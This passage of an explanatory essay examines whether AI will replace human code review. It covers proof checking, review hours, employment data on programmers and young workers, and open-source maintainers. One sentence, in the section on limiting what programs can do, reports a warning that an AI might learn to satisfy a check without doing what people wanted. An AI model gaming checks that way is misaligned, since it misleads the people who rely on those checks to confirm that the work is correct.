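A test checks one pair of values, while a proof covers every pair. Programs such as Lean can check each step of a proof mechanically, so the shop wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

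Proofs about software used to take enormous effort. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating-system core of just under 10,000 lines, after about 20 person-years of work. Some of them later helped extend the proof to the binary. AI could greatly reduce that effort. Niko Matsakis, a longtime designer of Rust, says in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026) that models can be quite good at proving theorems in Lean. He is also enthusiastic about Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs.

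But a proof is only as good as its specification. The rule above doesn't mention orders under £50, so a program that delivered everything free would satisfy it. The shop could add a second rule for smaller orders, but a program that obeyed both might still send customers' addresses to a stranger. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the outside world. If the specification wrongly assumed that the card company expects pounds, an AI could prove the refund function correct, but customers would still get 50p.

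Some questions can't be checked mechanically, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that the program meets a requirement. For these, Matsakis has the agent write down its reasoning and list the material it relied on. An automatic check confirms that the list is still accurate. At the shop, the list for the delivery rule might include the advertisement that Ben remembered. If someone changed the advertisement, the check would fail and the agent would have to redo its reasoning. No automatic check covers the reasoning itself, but other agents can reread it later and may find mistakes.

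A company can also limit what a program can do, whether or not anyone can read its code. A separate program could refuse any refund larger than the original payment, which would stop a £5,000 refund for £50 of goods but not a refund of only 50p. As es617 warns, these limits are software too, so they can have faults, and an AI might learn to satisfy a check without doing what people wanted.

If AI could reliably turn a specification into a binary, the specification would take the place of source code. Ana would edit a sentence to change the delivery rule. The shop would still have reason to let Ben read the new sentence before it affected customers, and he could still ask about vouchers.

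## What is happening to the people who review code?

Very few people review code as their whole job. Review is one task among many for developers, software architects, team leads and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. If it ended, each of them would have some hours free.

*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, doesn't list reviewing colleagues' code among a developer's duties, which include working out what users need, designing programs and planning how the parts fit together. The separate occupation of quality assurance analyst or tester comes closest to full-time checking. It had about 188,000 jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 1.7 million for developers. But testers mainly run programs to find faults, which they could still do if code review disappeared.

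### How many hours are at stake?

Most estimates of the time people spend reviewing code are between three and six hours a week. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median among 100 respondents was about three hours. The middle half reported between two and six, and a few reported as many as 16. Ten developers, architects and team leads in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) averaged four hours, and 84% of the research programmers in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) spent no more than five.

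Older figures are higher. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2013 estimate of 6.4 hours, and *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives 5.2 to 10 hours for projects at one German company.

Three to six hours is roughly 8% to 15% of a 40-hour week. These figures are mostly people's own estimates, and they date from before coding agents were as common as they are now. Companies may not know the true figure, because managers seldom set aside time for review when planning projects.

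Suppose a company has ten programmers who each spend four hours a week on review. If AI took over all of it, the company would save 40 hours a week, or one full-time job. It could employ nine people instead of ten, or keep all ten and build more. Even if Musk is completely right about code review, the direct effect on jobs would be fairly small, while AI that writes code affects a much larger part of a programmer's week.

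### When does automation save time?

The hours saved also depend on how many changes there are. If the volume of changes is multiplied by *m* and AI handles a share *a* of the reviewing, then:

new review time = old review time × *m* × (1 − *a*)

If the number of changes doubles and 60% of the reviewing is automated, six hours of reviewing a week falls to 4.8 hours (6 × 2 × 0.4). If the number of changes triples at the same level of automation, it rises to 7.2 hours.

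| Volume of changes | Weekly hours if AI handles 60% (previously six) | Share AI must handle to keep hours at six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 | 50% |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 67% |
| 5 times | 12 | 80% |
| 10 times | 24 | 90% |

Vercel merged 58% of changes in one large repository without a human reviewer. At that rate, people would spend less time on review than before unless the volume of changes grew to about 2.4 times its old level or more.

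The formula assumes that each change left for a person takes as long to review as before. That probably isn't true, since companies give AI the simplest changes first. If the remaining changes take 50% longer on average, the 4.8 hours in the first example become 7.2, and the reviewers lose time despite the automation. But an AI reviewer's comments could make the remaining reviews quicker.

### Are there fewer jobs for programmers?

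US employment of programmers is still growing, but more slowly than before. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used a national household survey to track occupations that involve a lot of programming. They estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. This let them separate trouble in the industries that employ coders from changes specific to coders.

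With this adjustment, annual growth in coder employment was about three percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than before it. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer coders than if the earlier trend had continued. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the method can't separate AI from anything else that affected coders across many industries at that time, such as companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

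The US government expects the number of software developer jobs to keep growing, by 10% from 2025 to 2035, compared with about 3% for all jobs. Its previous ten-year projection, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still gives, was 16%. But these projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that the methods used are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. Musk expects that it will, so the projections are little use as evidence against him.

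In the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers have done worse than experienced ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in those occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

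The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. These figures cover many occupations, including customer service. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, according to SUN MEDIA's *ChatGPT衝擊* (2026), which credits the figure to Stanford researchers.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports that US job advertisements for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7%. Developer advertisements had been about 37% below their pre-pandemic number in February 2025 and were still 27.5% below it in mid-2026.

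Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in job advertisements in the year to May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports the increase alongside a 20% fall in young developers' employment, and states in its subheading that AI is "locking out everyone except the experts". That is an overstatement, since 29% of the increase came from roles that were not senior. The 20% fall is probably the Stanford figure, which mostly covers the years before the recovery.

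The evidence on layoffs is weaker. In *Elon Musk*, a June article for investors, Moadel wrote that AI-related layoffs in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total, but gave no number or source. A layoff usually counts as AI-related because the employer blames AI, and some employers may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. In the payroll records, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study that found some signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

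### Where the 35% figure came from

Some articles about Musk's forecasts say that entry-level coding jobs have fallen by 35%. NDTV's June story says this in its summary, but its text refers to entry-level job postings in general. The story credits Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment data, and the World Economic Forum.

The figure comes from Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025). Its meaning had changed by the time it appeared on the Forum's website in March 2026, in *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work* by Diaz (2026), an executive at the outsourcing company Cognizant.

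| Where it appeared | What fell by 35% | The part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs, August 2025 | Advertisements for entry-level graduate jobs of every kind, since January 2023 | Some of the fall |
| Diaz, March 2026 | "Entry-level jobs" in the last 18 months | "In large part because of AI" |
| NDTV's summary, June 2026 | Entry-level coding jobs | The fall came "as companies adopt AI programming tools" |

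The original figure therefore counts job advertisements rather than people in work, and it isn't specific to programming. Revelio Labs also found that advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by 33% where exposure to AI was low and by more than 40% where it was high. Most of the fall would probably have happened without AI, since advertisements for jobs that AI could hardly do fell nearly as much.

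A more careful comparison by Revelio Labs does suggest that AI played some part. After adjusting for industry and general trends, an extra ten percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 11% fewer job postings for entry-level roles and 7% more for other roles.

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) has a better figure for software. It used nearly all US online job advertisements and found that vacancies for junior developers fell 14–15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. Employers also began asking for more experience in jobs with the same titles, so part of the change is that entry-level jobs are now harder to get.

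### How much of this is due to AI?

Three other changes at about the same time would have reduced the hiring of programmers even if nobody had released ChatGPT. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies stopped expanding after a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change that year made it more expensive in the short term to pay people to develop software.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap among young workers barely changed when they accounted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. But their measure of that response comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap also remained when they left out technology companies or computer occupations, so a technology slump did not cause the whole pattern. That test can't show what caused the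 fall among young developers, because it leaves them out.

Adjusting for education made the largest difference. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment had grown 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to nine points. That figure could be too low, though, because AI may be replacing the knowledge people gain from a degree.

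The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only about two in a large government survey, and two points could be chance. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

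The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties to weak hiring across the economy. Only about one in ten of them works in the technology industry, where employment has fallen just 0.7% since 2023. The argument is good for graduates in general but weaker for young programmers, who could be doing badly even if total employment in the industry barely changes.

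Some companies that use a lot of AI are hiring more. SUN MEDIA describes a June 2026 analysis of more than 21,500 US businesses by Revelio Labs and the financial technology company Ramp. Businesses that spent more on AI increased their staff by about 10% and their junior hiring by about 12%. A growing business can afford both more AI and more staff, so the AI may not have caused the hiring.

AI could raise or lower the number of programmers, even if it makes each of them far more productive. Suppose each programmer can produce twice as much software. If customers want only 1.5 times as much at the lower price, companies will need 25% fewer programmers. If customers want three times as much, companies will need 50% more. Crane and Soto think an increase in programmers is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to think of new uses for cheap software.

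### Are people spending more time on review?

The evidence suggests that people are doing more reviewing, although it rarely includes direct measurements of hours. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. If each review had taken as long as before, someone who spent six hours a week reviewing would have needed nine and a half, but reviewers probably limited the increase by approving more changes without comment.

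Reviews also take longer to finish. Osmani cites Faros AI's finding that the median review lasted more than five times as long after teams began using AI heavily. A review can stay open for days while nobody looks at it, so this doesn't necessarily mean reviewers spent five times as long on each change.

In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, 47% of the programmers surveyed expected to spend more time on review in five years, 30% expected no change and 23% expected to spend less. They answered before any of the main products could approve changes on their own, and some might answer differently now.

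It is harder to tell whether employers are looking for reviewers. Westby and colleagues' study found that the remaining advertisements for junior developers put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail. Reviewers need these skills, but so do people in many other jobs. Diaz suggests that new graduates could start by checking AI's output, and says that Cognizant hired 25,000 of them in 2025. Diaz accepts that they would need help from experienced colleagues. A graduate who has never handled a refund, for example, may not think to ask whether a number means pounds or pence.

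### What has happened to open-source maintainers?

Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, so employment figures don't show how AI has affected them. Strangers can send them AI-written changes, sometimes without having read the code. Osmani quotes a developer who complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

Using an AI reviewer can add to maintainers' reviewing work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who had not, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, though Copilot may have written some of the extra comments. To spend less time reviewing overall, a maintainer would have had to spend at least 9% less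 time on each pull request.

The researchers suggest that people send more changes when they expect quick feedback. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group. They also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines. Pull requests from automated accounts kept rising. Maintainers may also have turned to Copilot just as their projects were getting busier, which could explain some of the early jump.

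People's pull requests were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, with about a 4% higher chance of being merged at any given moment. For pull requests from automated accounts, that chance was about 21% lower. Most of those accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a library, rather than coding agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about how Copilot handles AI-written changes, many of which arrive through people's own accounts.

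Other maintainers have tried to reduce the number of submissions they receive. In January 2026 the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports of security holes, after a surge of poor AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time. Somebody had to read each report, even though these were not code changes. Rahman and colleagues note that some projects restrict or reject AI-written contributions. They also cite a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and fuller discussion during review.

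Some maintainers don't reply. In one study that Osmani cites, 38% of the rejected pull requests from coding agents failed because reviewers abandoned them. Not replying protects maintainers' time, but they can miss a useful change along with the bad ones.

Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, uses AI to decide where to look first. A coding agent sorts a batch of pull requests into those that seem safe to merge, those that need more work and those that are high-risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and much longer on the risky ones, and never merges a change just because the agent approved it. This saves time only if the agent rarely puts a dangerous change in the safe group, where it gets the least attention.

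### The most valuable skill, or the next to be automated?

Osmani calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now". When anyone can produce code easily, the scarce skill is knowing whether to trust it. The growth in senior vacancies fits this view. So does the distinction Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw between knowledge learned from written material and knowledge gained through practice. An AI can read in the shop's code that `refund` expects pence, but Ben's habit of asking about vouchers comes from years of seeing what goes wrong with prices.

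If companies were competing for people who can review code, they would probably be paying them more. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found little difference in base pay growth between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior programmer's income, so these figures may miss some raises.

In the same essay, Osmani also says the reviewer is the next role people are designing out of the process. A shortage of reviewers makes automatic approval more attractive, because Ben's time becomes more valuable and the shop gains more by not needing it. Osmani expects people to keep making the most important decisions, such as whether a change is worth making, and to check samples of the rest.

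Both views could be right, because a skill can become more valuable while fewer people use it. Suppose the shop's ten programmers together spend 40 hours a week on review, and AI reduces this to eight hours spent reviewing payment code and the rules the agents follow. Each of those eight hours would matter more than any of the original 40, and the shop might pay well for them, but one person could do all the work in a day.

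That person would also need a successor. If companies keep hiring fewer juniors, few people may have the experience to do those eight hours well in ten years. A company that expects AI to take over the rest of review before then has little reason to train anyone, but if it is wrong, it can't quickly make up for the missing years of training.
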